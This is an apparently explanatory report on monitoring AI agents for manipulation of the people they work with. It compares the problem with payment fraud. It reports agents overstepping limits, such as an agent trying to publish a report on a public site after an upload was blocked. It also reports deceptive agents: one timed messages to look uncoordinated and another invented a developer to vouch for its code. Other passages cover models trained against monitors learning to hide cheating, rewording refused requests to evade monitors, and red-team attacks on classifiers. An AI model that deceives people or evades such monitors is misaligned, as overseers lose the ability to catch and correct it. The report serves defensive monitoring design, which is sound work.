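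Another option is to check the evidence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who can earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6, overstate their income at 0.3, or overstate their assets at 0.2. Being accepted is worth 1, and being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5 per cent of false claims, the expected cost of overstating assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.3, the lowest of the three options. If it detects 40 per cent, that cost rises to 1.0 and overstating income costs 1.1, so the applicant earns the qualification instead.

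By the same arithmetic, a lender would achieve little if it tightened its checks on assets but not on income. Overstating income would still cost the applicant 0.4, less than qualifying is worth, so the applicant would overstate income instead of assets.

Faking brings no net gain when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is at least as large as the saving from faking. In this example, the lender needs to detect only 20 per cent of false claims about assets and 15 per cent of those about income. Stricter checks would deter nobody else and would wrongly accuse more honest applicants, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that it is better to tune the amount of checking than to maximise it.

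### How payment fraud moved

Payments offer examples of this kind of switching. Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website. The Federal Reserve report *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) shows that chips authenticated 3.2 per cent of in-person card spending in the United States in 2015 and 26.4 per cent in 2016. Over that year, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The fraudulent share of all card spending stayed at about 0.135 per cent.

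These figures don't prove that the same criminals moved online. Remote fraud grew by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, so part of the growth probably had other causes. Hayashi's *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2025) found that, unlike in many other countries, the rate of remote fraud did not surge immediately after the switch to chips. For most debit cards it rose gradually over the following decade, and Hayashi's update, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026), shows that it was still rising in 2023.

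British figures cover a longer period. UK Finance credits chips with a long decline in counterfeit card fraud, which caused losses of £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals typically use the remaining fakes in countries that have not yet adopted chips. Between 2016 and 2025, cases of remote purchase fraud rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million.

Losses from remote purchase fraud nevertheless fell slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million, because the average loss per case dropped from £300 to £132. UK Finance partly credits one-time passcodes, even though criminals often trick customers into revealing them. A control that opponents can get round may still be worth having if it limits the harm from each success.

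Scams involving bank transfers have shifted too. In 2020, more than half of the losses from authorised fraud came from payments that criminals diverted from a genuine payee. By 2025 that share had fallen to just under a quarter, while losses from payments that reached the intended payee, who was dishonest, had grown by 35 per cent in a year. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes a similar pattern across Europe, where strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but criminals increasingly manipulate payers.

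Securing the next route can also work. A briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) says that Australia and France later reduced their remote fraud rates with measures such as stronger authentication and real-time monitoring.

If an operator monitors only permission prompts, manipulation could disappear there while increasing in emails or in agents' summaries of finished work. A fall in alerts on one channel is therefore weak evidence that manipulation has fallen overall until the operator has audited the others.

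### Choosing alerts when an opponent can predict the choice

Reviewers create another boundary when they choose which alerts to read. If they always read the same kinds first and run out of time, an opponent who knows this can trigger only the kinds they never reach.

Suppose 200 alerts a day concern requests that could each do $10,000 of harm, and another 200 concern requests that could each do $30,000. Reviewers have time for 180 alerts, and a review always prevents the harm. The opponent knows how reviewers choose which alerts to review and makes whichever request will do more harm on average.

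| How reviewers choose | Chance of review, $10,000 request | Chance of review, $30,000 request | Expected harm from the opponent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful first | 0% | 90% | $10,000 |
| Every alert equally likely | 45% | 45% | $16,500 |
| Weighted lottery | 17.5% | 72.5% | $8,250 |

The weighted lottery does best because it makes both requests equally unattractive to the agent. It is more likely to select the more harmful requests, but it can select any kind.

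*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a much harder problem, in which alerts build up over time and one attack can set off several kinds of alert. The attacker knows the reviewers' policy and past choices, but not which alerts they will pick next. The paper uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, to find a good attack against each defence and a good defence against each attack, and repeats this until neither side gains much from another round.

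In a test on computer intrusions, the resulting policy did 50 per cent better than spreading reviews evenly across kinds of alert. Following the detection software's own fixed priorities did worse than the even spread. On card fraud, the policy typically did at least 25 per cent better than the alternatives. But it did 8 to 13 per cent worse than an older method when the attacker went for the most valuable frauds, so planning for a very clever attacker can weaken the defence against a less clever one.

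Few agents could know this much about the reviewers. An operator can still protect itself with little effort by giving most reviews to the highest-scoring alerts and using a weighted lottery to choose which other alerts to review.

### How far agents resemble fraudsters

Fraudsters learn from experience, and McKenzie writes in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* that former fraudsters usually go on to start another fraud. An agent often begins each session with no memory of the last one, although agents in the AI Security Institute's tests left notes that later agents used. Even without such notes, agents' requests can adapt to the monitor. An agent may change its approach during a task, developers may train it in a way that rewards whatever the monitor misses, or people may choose models and prompts that set off few alerts.

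**During a task.** The evidence that agents reason about being caught comes mainly from individual incidents, such as the AI Security Institute's agent that timed its messages to look uncoordinated. But an agent can also get around a control without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The agent had tried the next available route, as a fraudster does when faced with a chip card, but it was only trying to finish its job.

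An agent can also reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of passing the monitor, an agent would have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 90 per cent chance within 20. The real chances should be lower, because a monitor would often flag a reworded request for the same reason as the original. But rewording takes an agent almost no effort, so the operator should still count refusals and bring in a person after a few.

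Suppose that during training, a developer subtracts 5 points of reward whenever the monitor flags a request, and a false claim gains the agent 1 point by getting its work approved. Lying then increases the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor flags fewer than one in five such claims. Training would tend to remove lies that the monitor flags 89 per cent of the time and keep those it flags 10 per cent of the time. There might be much less lying overall, but the share the monitor catches would fall from 89 per cent to 10 per cent.

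Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, while a second model read its written reasoning to detect cheating. When they included the second model's verdicts in the reward and trained for long enough, the first model still cheated at a significant rate but wrote reasoning that hid its intentions. This is the most direct evidence that training against a monitor can make the monitor ineffective. However, the monitor read private reasoning, not requests to people. A request has to persuade someone, which may limit how far training can disguise it.

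Training can also teach a model to misbehave only where misbehaving works. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models learned to manipulate only vulnerable users. If a monitor often missed manipulation in one kind of request, training could likewise teach a model to manipulate mainly through those requests.

An operator can create the same pressure without training, by choosing the prompt that leads to the fewest catches. Suppose it tries two prompts for its agents, with a million requests under each, and reviewers check every alert. Under the first prompt, agents send 20 manipulative requests and the monitor catches 18. Under the second, they send 40 subtler ones and it catches 12. The second prompt looks better, but the monitor misses 28 manipulative requests instead of two. Comparing a few prompts applies much less pressure than thousands of rounds of training, but it still mistakes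 fewer catches for less manipulation.

Attacks selected against one model can work on another company's model, but their success rate on one system is a poor guide to their rate on the next. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 hidden-instruction attacks, ten times each, on several coding agents. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of their resistance, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent when an automatic reviewer checked its actions.

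The biggest difference from fraud is that the developer and the operator have some control over the agents being monitored. The developer decides what to reward, and the operator decides which model to use, so they can avoid some adaptation. A bank could only react to that adaptation, because it cannot choose its criminals or decide what they learn.

### The Apollo Research exercise

Anthropic and Apollo Research tested how well a monitor improves after an attack. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's classifier would block them. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats, and many other kinds of failure.

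Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and what rules applied to the data. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

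Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If the old version also missed 12 per cent of the unseen attacks, the other two figures imply that the new one missed nearly 8 per cent:

12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%

The results on the unseen attacks matter more, because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the shared ones. Improvement on the unseen attacks shows that the changes work beyond the shared examples. The new misses show that a change can help overall and still open gaps, so an operator should rerun its old tests after every fix.

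Synthetic attacks are useful for comparing two versions of a monitor on the same cases and for finding specific weaknesses. They cannot show how much a monitor misses in real use, because nobody knows whether real failures resemble them. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7 per cent should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic. The real miss rate could be lower if real overreach is clumsier than these attacks, or higher if it looks more like ordinary work.

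The exercise also covered only one round, so Apollo's results don't show how the new version would do against attacks designed to beat it. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether false alarms increased. The classifier judged actions rather than messages to people, but extra context would probably help a request monitor too, since it makes false claims easier to check.

### Which defences are likely to last

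Keeping a monitor's rules secret is the easiest defence but probably the least durable. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a detector can leak, and outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. An agent sees which of its requests people refuse, and later models may train on published accounts of a monitor. Some rules also work better when agents know them. For example, honest agents will get passwords from the company's vault if they know they must. An operator could therefore publish the procedures it expects agents to follow and keep its thresholds and test cases private.

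McKenzie, who used to work at the payments company Stripe, suggests that investigators can keep a warning sign confidential by using it to decide which businesses to examine, then basing the case on discrepancies in ordinary records. A reviewer could likewise open an alert because of a private score but refuse the request because the log contradicts it. The refusal would then reveal only that someone had checked the log.

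Random checks remain useful even if an opponent knows about them, as the weighted lottery shows. They deter agents less than they deter people, because an agent may lose nothing when a reviewer catches it. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms, if the loss from being caught is close to zero, even frequent checks won't make faking unprofitable. Checks before the action therefore matter more than penalties afterwards. McKenzie cites research on fraudulent ambulance rides to dialysis clinics that America's Medicare programme paid for. Criminal prosecutions reduced the fraud by only about 20 per cent, while requiring approval in advance reduced it by 68 per cent.

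Checks based on evidence that is easy for an honest agent to provide but hard to fake should stay effective longer than checks that depend on secrecy. McKenzie recommends asking a business for a quick phone video of its workspace. A real machine shop can film one in a minute, but a fraudster running dozens of invented firms will struggle to produce them, although AI video tools are weakening this test. For an agent, the equivalent is a record it cannot edit. An agent that ran the tests it reports already has this record, while one that lied would have to run them and pass to get it. Polite wording and detailed explanations are poor evidence because a language model can produce either with almost no effort.

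Some features of a request are hard to disguise because the request depends on them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who cannot remove a malware link from a message without defeating the message's purpose. Similarly, an agent can reword a request for server access, but it still has to ask for the access. A monitor that gives more weight to what an agent asks for than to how it asks should be harder to evade.

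A developer's most important defence is to keep the monitor's scores out of training, but this is hard to do. Even if nobody adds the scores to the reward, a monitor that blocks requests during training will make some tasks fail, and the agent will learn from those failures. Removing flagged sessions from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because any manipulation that remains is what the monitor missed.

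A better approach is to train on simulated tasks where the developer knows the facts. If the agent says the tests passed when they failed, the developer can penalise the false statement whether or not a monitor would have noticed it. This works for factual claims but is much less useful for guilt trips and subtle pressure, where someone still has to judge the wording. For those, the developer could use one monitor in training and a different one in live use. The second should rely on different evidence, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things.

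## Deciding what happens after an alert

A monitor only produces alerts, even if it holds up well against adaptation. The operator still has to decide what to do about a flagged request and the agent that sent it. More than 99 per cent of the example company's alerts are false, so the usual response must be tolerable to people when the agent was honest.

### Seven responses and their costs

The table lists responses from mildest to most severe. The drawbacks follow from how each response works, and nobody has measured them for agents' requests.

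| Response | What happens | Cost if the request was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor delivers the request and stores it with its score | Almost nothing, though the record may contain private material |
| Warn | The monitor delivers the request with a note on what looks wrong | A few seconds, some honest requests refused, and less attention to the next warning |
| Delay | The monitor holds the request for a fixed time | An idle agent and perhaps a missed deadline |
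| Check through another channel | A reviewer confirms the agent's claim with a source it doesn't control, such as the colleague it names | A few minutes of work and an interruption for the colleague |
| Second reviewer | Someone the agent did not ask must also approve | About ten minutes of work, plus the time in the queue |
| Block | The monitor refuses the request and gives the agent a reason | A failed task, or an agent that finds another route without asking |
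| Stop the agent | The operator ends the session and withdraws its access | The unfinished work, and perhaps a half-made change that someone has to repair |

These can be combined, and some are of little use alone. A delay prevents harm only if somebody uses the time to check the request or think again.

The severe responses need much better evidence than an alert provides. The example monitor flags about 225 honest requests for every manipulative one. Automatically blocking every flagged request would be worthwhile only if a successful manipulation did more than 225 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. With the $10,000 harm assumed earlier, a wrong block would have to cost less than about $44, and one that wastes an hour of an engineer's time costs more than that.

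A warning is far less disruptive because it leaves the decision with the person who received the request, but its effectiveness depends on how well that person decides.

### Why the person asked is a weak last check

In card fraud, the customer is well placed to check an alert because they know whether they made the payment. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes recent systems that skip the investigator and text cardholders directly about the riskiest payments, though it warns that careless use can damage customers' trust. Asking the person is less reliable when an AI agent has deceived them, because they may see nothing wrong and may not be reading closely.

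Anthropic's August 2026 study measured how closely people read by planting one dangerous command in each session. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same set of commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in this table.

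| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column is the most relevant to using a person as a last check. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, people caught six, or about 5 per cent. Adding a person after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

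People also refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when each command appeared, so part of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to read plans because each one covers a whole piece of work and gives them something to have an opinion about. This suggests that an operator will get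 more thought from its staff by asking them fewer, larger questions. It doesn't show that people would notice a lie in a plan, since many of the rejections probably mean that the user preferred another approach.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the study. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and might have been more careful with a live database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a good check has to allow harmless commands as well as stop harmful ones.

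More importantly for a request monitor, the testers saw harmful commands with no argument in their favour, whereas a manipulative request comes with a reason to say yes. People would probably do worse when given a good reason, and the classifier might too if it had to read the agent's arguments. Neither the 13.6 nor the 89 per cent is a reliable estimate for manipulative requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

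Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat to ordinary organisations than sophisticated manipulation. His team's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day, and a person must approve each one. The two threats make each other worse, because deceiving a reviewer who has stopped reading takes little skill.

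### Bank warnings and name checks

Banks have tried for years to help customers who are about to approve a payment to a fraudster. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested different warnings on 8,958 British adults. Each participant considered three payments in a simulated banking app: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned more if they made the genuine payments and avoided the fraudulent one.

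Some versions of the app added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. Some showed warnings mainly on payments that looked risky, instead of on every payment.

| Version of the app | People who made the fraudulent payment | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings on risky payments only | No significant change | 65% |
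| Warnings on risky payments plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

Better-targeted warnings alone did not reduce fraud, although they disrupted fewer honest payments. The buttons did reduce it, perhaps because they reminded people that they could stop and gave them an easy way to do so. Another version, which added text about how much the customer stood to lose, cut the share who paid the fraudster only from 22 to 18 per cent. Its effect had faded by the third payment, while the buttons still worked.

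A warning on an agent's request should therefore include buttons such as "ask for evidence", "send to a reviewer" or "decide later". Suppose the example company added these to its 402 daily alerts and its staff reacted as the participants did. Warnings with buttons would stop about one more manipulative request every three days than ordinary warnings, but they would also lead staff to turn down 28 more honest requests a day. At $10,000 per manipulation, the buttons are worth adding if each lost honest request costs less than about $114.

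Real staff might react differently. The researchers had told participants that some payments might be fraudulent, and one in three was. At work, a person could see hundreds of false warnings before a true one. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the UK's payments regulator, predicts that people who see warnings on routine payments will learn to click past them, so it recommends fewer warnings.

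A payee-name check gives the customer evidence as well as advice. It compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, which a fraudster can't easily change. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), Britain's largest banking groups began introducing these checks in 2020, covering about 90 per cent of transactions on the two main transfer systems. APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the customer approves.

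Where a check appears may affect how well it works. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021) reports early results from 1,478 people who started a payment in one app and authorised it in their bank's app. When the name check and the fraud warning both appeared in the bank's app, 20 per cent fell for the fraud. When the name check moved to the first app and the warning stayed in the bank's app, about 26 per cent did. Putting both in the first app made no significant difference. The sample was only half complete, but the result favours showing the user everything the monitor has found on one screen, next to the approve button.

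A name check also fails if the other party can choose the name. Singapore's PayNow payment service let customers pick a nickname, and scammers used it to pose as real people and organisations. The banks withdrew nicknames for retail customers in June 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The AI Security Institute's agent similarly invented a developer to vouch for its code. A monitor should therefore show who controls an account as well as its name.

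### Delays and refunds

The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* announced that banks could hold a suspicious payment for an extra 72 hours. A bank can do this only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs more time to investigate. Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud* adds that the bank must tell the customer about the delay as soon as possible and explain it.

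Holding a request for 72 hours would make most agents useless, but even an hour might be enough to expose an invented deadline, which many manipulative requests rely on. Real emergencies need a way around the hold, such as an on-call reviewer who can release a request within minutes.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, proposed to judge banks' power to delay payments by tracking how many delayed payments are later completed, how many are found to be fraudulent, and how long the delays last. An operator of AI agents can track the same things for requests held for review. If reviewers release nearly every held request unchanged, the holds probably do more harm than good.

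Britain has also changed who pays when a scam succeeds. Braithwaite (2024), in *'Authorized push payment' bank fraud*, explains that older rules left most victims with no route to redress, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, split equally between the sending and receiving firms. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), firms had refunded £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88 per cent of the losses.

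Frontier Economics evaluated the new rules for the regulator and found that the value of these scams was about 21 per cent (£73 million a year) lower in the first year than in 2023. The rules changed for every firm at once, so there was no control group. However, the largest falls were at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the highest rates of scam payments cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent. Their defences included closer monitoring, payment holds and specialist staff, and the evaluation can't separate their effects.

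Some of the fraud probably moved to payments abroad, which the rules don't cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. UK Finance also objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims take a long time to report. The evaluation measures losses only from scams reported within six months and includes no conclusion about those reported later.

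The refunds suggest that a company should charge the cost of a successful manipulation to the team that runs its agents and monitor, because that team can prevent the next one. Blaming the employee who clicked "approve" gives the team little reason to improve and encourages employees to hide their mistakes. The team should still pay the fee for reviewers' time, so that it has no reason to flag everything.

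Refunds could make customers careless, and protection from blame could do the same to employees. In Britain, firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care. This is weak evidence that refunds don't make customers careless, because only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy.

The stronger controls also caused trouble for honest customers. One company told Frontier Economics that some payments took six to 16 screens to complete, and that one customer lost access to online banking after spending £13. When one bank made customers use a card reader for their first payment to a merchant, the share who finished paying fell by about ten percentage points. These complaints come from a firm that benefits from easy payments, and the evaluation found little sign of wider harm.

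### Coached victims and manipulated employees

Warnings and delays work much less well when a scammer has prepared the victim for them. The scammer might say the bank's staff are part of the fraud, or tell the victim to describe the transfer as a payment to a builder. The victim then lies to the bank, believing this will protect their money. Nobody coached the participants in Akesson and colleagues' experiment, so the results may be too optimistic for scams of this kind.

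Banks told Frontier Economics that their specialist staff often had to speak to such customers directly to get them to think again, which the banks call "breaking the spell". Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed, according to UK Finance.

In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8 per cent of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. The Singapore Police Force estimates that it and its partners saved victims at least S$127.1 million in those six months by contacting them while the scam was under way. Victims lost S$410.6 million in the same period.

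Scammers who pose as a supplier or a senior manager also target employees, who have authority to spend their company's money. Singapore's losses from this kind of fraud nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026.

An employee deceived by an agent can mislead a reviewer without meaning to. Suppose an agent tells an engineer that the security team has approved a release. The reviewer asks the engineer whether security has approved it, and the engineer says yes. The reviewer now seems to have two sources, but the engineer is only repeating what the agent said. It would be better to ask the engineer, "How do you know?" and then call the security team, using contact details from the company directory rather than from the agent. Garcia recommends having a second agent prepare such checks, so that the alert lists whom to call and what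 to ask.

An agent could also openly coach the employee, for instance by writing, "If anyone asks, say this is routine maintenance." Honest agents seldom need to tell people what to say to a reviewer, so flagging such messages would be a good rule for the monitor, though nobody has tested it.

The timing and wording of a warning probably matter too. Axiom Economics notes that some people are already committed by the time they reach the payment screen and want to finish. So a monitor that warns the engineer when the agent first makes a doubtful claim may help more than one that waits for the final approval. A warning like "The log shows two failed tests" is easier to accept than "this agent may be manipulating you", and it gives the engineer something to check.

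### OpenAI's misalignment monitoring

OpenAI already runs a system that can stop an agent, the most severe response to an alert. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains the system to developers who build agents on the company's models. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions to check that the agent is following the user's instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It is not designed to look for manipulation in messages to people.

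The review runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't delay the agent when nothing is wrong. But a harmful action may be finished before the system flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. Auto mode instead checks each action before it runs. For a request monitor, a review that runs alongside the agent would be too late to keep a password secret, but it could still catch an agent that is slowly building up trust.

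How much the system can do depends on how the developer connects to OpenAI. If the connection preserves the conversation in certain ways, the system can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation and block them. With other connections to the same interface, it can only alert the developer. It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, a different interface. Before relying on such a service, an operator should find out which of its agents the service can stop.

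When the system stops a conversation, OpenAI tells developers to halt further actions, not to retry automatically, to keep the records, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what they wanted. Developers have no general way to resume the conversation, so a false alarm can mean losing all the unfinished work. The alert may give only a category of concern or no reason at all, so developers need their own logs to work out what happened.

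OpenAI says that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed, and that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but it gives no error rates. It also advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, as Anthropic does for high-stakes changes to live systems. Because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, whoever gives that approval should have time to review the action properly.

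### Choosing a response by stakes and reversibility

An operator that knows little about its monitor's accuracy can still choose sensible responses based on what is at stake and whether it can be undone. Garcia uses a similar test and asks for human approval of anything that can't be undone. The table gives one response to an alert from the monitor and another to manipulation that a reviewer has confirmed.

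| Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Example | When the monitor raises an alert | Once a reviewer confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Reorganise a folder of drafts | Log it | Tell the user and undo the change |
| Low | No | Send a routine email to a supplier | Warn the user and offer a way to postpone | Block it and correct the agent |
| High | Yes | Accept code that is not yet live | Warn, and review it before the code goes live | Remove the code and stop the agent |
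| High | No | Reveal customers' records to an outsider | Hold it for a second reviewer, who checks the claims through another channel | Block it, stop the agent and check its other sessions |

The operator should classify actions in advance, because an agent seeking approval has an incentive to describe its action as harmless. Some actions are harder to undo than they look. An engineer can switch an alarm back on in seconds but can't undo what happened while it was off, and a company can change a shared password but can't take back files that someone has already copied. Requests to turn off an alarm or share a password therefore belong in the last row.

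The last row is the only one in which an alert alone delays the agent. If one in ten alerts at the example company fell in that row, reviewers would have about 40 urgent cases a day, well below the 180 they can handle, and could spend the remaining time on the other rows. An operator with a much larger share of irreversible requests would have to add reviewers or give its agents safer work.

The response can also become more severe as evidence builds up. It might be a warning after one doubtful claim, a hold after a second in the same session, and a stop after a claim that the log contradicts. It helps if the operator can restrict an agent partially, for example by withdrawing its access to live systems while letting it finish its tests. Partial restrictions are hard to add later. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked about softer limits on victims' bank accounts, the government replied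 that these would require significant changes to the banks' systems and that it would not prioritize them.

### Whether overriding people is paternalistic

A monitor that holds back a message or cancels an approval can look paternalistic, because it overrides a competent adult's choice for their own good and treats them as needing protection from words. Most of the alerts that trigger these actions are also false.

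The objection is weaker than it sounds when people use agents at work. An engineer who approves the deletion of a customer database is risking the company's property and the customers' data, neither of which belongs to her. Many companies already require two signatures on a large payment, and nobody considers this an insult to the first person who signs. The objection is much stronger when people use agents to manage their own money and files.

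Singapore has gone furthest in overriding people's choices about their own money. Its Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. SingaporeLegalAdvice describes the law as protection for people who refuse to believe that someone is deceiving them. An order is a last resort, lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, and the person can still withdraw money for living expenses. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) called the measures intrusive. The government based its case on victims like a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

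Singapore's police have used the power sparingly. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports 12 orders by 15 February 2026. Nine were still in force, the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer, and two had run out after the maximum number of renewals. By comparison, the police sent text alerts to more than 26,000 victims in 2025. Twelve cases are too few to show whether the orders work, and the two that ran out may have ended before the victims changed their minds. But they do show that a government can have this power without using it on everyone who ignores a warning.

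Defenders of such powers can also argue that a deceived person hasn't really made the choice they seem to have made. An engineer who approves an update because she believes the tests passed has not agreed to an update that failed them. This is a good argument for telling her about the failed tests, even if she never asked, but a weaker one for blocking the update once she knows and still wants it, unless other people would bear the harm.

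Auto mode offers a compromise for personal use. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user still makes the final decision, but has to deliberately switch auto mode off or run the command by hand to go ahead. Because an agent might persuade the user to do this, a company should also require a second person's approval when the secrets belong to the company or its customers.

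## Testing the monitor and weighing its costs

An operator can choose sensible responses to alerts without knowing exactly how accurate its monitor is, but it needs test results to tell whether the monitor is worth running. The measures that researchers most often publish provide little information about rare events.

### Measures that mislead

When a monitor scores requests, its recall and false-positive rate both depend on the threshold the operator picks. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative request scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

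Two monitors with an AUC of 0.99 can perform very differently. Suppose monitor A scores 98 per cent of manipulative requests above every legitimate request and scatters the other 2 per cent randomly among the legitimate ones. Monitor B scores every manipulative request above 99 per cent of the legitimate ones, but below the remaining 1 per cent. With 100,000 requests a day, monitor A can catch 98 per cent of the manipulation without a false alarm. Monitor B raises 1,000 false alerts a day before it catches anything, so reviewers who only have time for 180 would never see a manipulative request. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it gives weight to thresholds that no operator could use in practice.

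The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R, is misleading because it changes with the base rate. The example monitor has 89 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.94 on a test set where half the requests are manipulative, but 0.009 on the example company's real requests.

It is better to fix the false-positive rate first and then report recall at that rate. The operator can work out the rate from its alert budget. For example, if it can review 180 alerts for every 100,000 requests, it can allow a rate of about 0.18 per cent. Recall can fall steeply as the allowed rate is lowered, so a test report should give recall at several rates, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. A graph of the results needs a logarithmic scale for the false-positive rate, or the low rates that matter will be squeezed against the left edge.

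Recall should also count only alerts that come in time. In their benchmark for monitors of AI misuse, Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carried out the attacker's goal. In attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps, one of the best monitors flagged 93 per cent of the harmful transcripts, but its first flag fell inside the window in at most 50 per cent. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A reviewer opening such an alert may find nothing wrong and clear the session before the real problem arrives. For a request monitor, the window closes when the person acts, so an operator should measure how many manipulative requests the monitor flags before then.

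The legitimate test cases should also include messages in which an agent reports a harmful instruction that it ignored, because punishing an agent for such a message would be a bad mistake. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge only the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies. A request monitor might similarly flag an honest agent that tells its user, "This web page told me to ask for your password, and I ignored it."

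### Scores that are too coarse

Most of the monitors in the benchmark rate suspicion from 1 to 10, which limits how strict the operator can make the alert threshold. Suppose a monitor gives a 10 to one legitimate request in 200. Even the strictest threshold then flags 0.5 per cent of legitimate requests, which is 500 false alerts a day at the example company. The reviewers can't use the scores to pick the 180 most suspicious, because all 500 are rated 10.

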